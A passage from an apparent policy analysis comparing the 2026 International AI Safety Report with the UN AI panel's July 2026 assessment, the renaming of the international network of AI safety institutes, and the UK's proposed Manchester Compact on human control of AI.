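| Gaps between countries | No section | Two of eight main findings |
| Copyright | No section | Passing mentions |

The panel covered most of the topics that Bengio's group had dropped, but only briefly, because it had about 40 pages for both benefits and risks. Its main passage on discrimination is two sentences long, so governments still have no thorough international assessment of bias. The panel gives the environment one paragraph and lists it among the evidence gaps, but plans a separate brief on it.

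Lack of time is part of the reason. The panel first met in March 2026 and published on 1 July, after one meeting in person and more than 60 online.

### What mandate and membership explain

Comparing the International AI Safety Report with the UN panel's assessment comes close to a natural experiment. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and at least two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the report's 2026 edition. The panel also cites that edition several times. If evidence alone determined priorities, the two lists of risks should be very similar.

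However, comparing the two reports doesn't isolate the effect of diplomacy. They differ partly because Bengio's group deliberately left some subjects to the panel, and because the panel had five more months of evidence, including Anthropic's Mythos model. Features of the panel's report that follow from its instructions or its members are more informative.

The panel's mandate explains much of what it covered. The Assembly asked for an assessment of "opportunities, risks and impacts", so the panel wrote a chapter on AI in science, health, education and agriculture, whereas Bengio's report concentrates on risks. The resolution also said that the panel's work would help countries build their own capacity in AI. This is a major theme of the July report, in which the panel argues that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards.

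The Assembly put capacity-building in the resolution six months before it appointed the panel. On the day of the appointment, China's representative urged the panel to treat the subject as a "core issue", and the panel went on to give it a lot of space. That could reflect Chinese influence, but the panel would have had reason to cover capacity-building even if China had said nothing.

Membership probably matters too. Eight of the UN panel's 40 members come from African countries. Nearly everyone who wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report works at an institution in Europe or North America, although the report's advisory panel is more varied. The report treats AI's weakness in less common languages as a limit on performance, but the UN panel presents it as a danger. The panel cites Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation has turned "intravenous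 antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

Languages may be among the panel's main findings partly because some of its members study them. The panel's estimate that over 1,000 languages are ready for AI but remain unserved comes from a paper co-written by one member, Anna Korhonen. Another member, Tuka Alhanai, co-wrote a study it cites on African languages. Experts normally cite their own work, and this doesn't make the findings wrong.

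None of this shows a government telling a member what to write. The members promised not to take instructions from any government, and they had full discretion over the content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund helped pay for the work, but the list of risks shows no obvious sign of their preferences. Governments influenced the work earlier, when they wrote the mandate and the rules for choosing members.

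### The network of institutes loses "safety"

The cooperation that began in Seoul became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

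The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the network's coordinator. By then both the UK and US institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names, and they may have wanted the network to match, though no public document shows either government asking for this. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes still have "safety" in their names.

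The new name describes the network's work fairly well. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, the members presented their first guidance for outside organisations that test AI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it as advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full ability. An evaluator could use the same advice to test for bias or hacking skill. The network has thus avoided the political question of which harms matter most, which may help explain why the United States remains a member.

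Still, the members don't all follow the same practices. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible about methods, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or hack a system. The US institute stopped publishing its own evaluations the same year.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would put safety back at the centre of a major international agreement. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would call for the ability for people to intervene, incident reporting, and independent safety checks.

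The UK institute directors' letter of 29 November 2026 cannot have started this plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, had already reported on 22 September that Burnham wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" for a global agreement. The letter may have influenced what he wanted in the agreement, since his emphasis moved from national security to human control between September and the end of November.

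Such an agreement is harder to get at the G20, a group of large economies, than at a summit where the host can collect signatures, because G20 members normally act by consensus. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an analysis for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. The American record is discouraging, since the United States refused to sign in Paris, withheld its support from Bengio's second edition and voted against the UN panel. But it has stayed in the network of institutes, whose members are meant to agree on how to test AI while governments decide what to do about the results. The United States might therefore accept independent checks more easily than a rule about who must stay in control.

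The UN panel's next report is due in May 2027, in the middle of Britain's presidency. If the panel gives more space to loss of control, it will take further evidence to attribute the change to Burnham's campaign. Bengio was warning about loss of control long before Burnham took office, and the panel had already written in July 2026 that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI were lacking.
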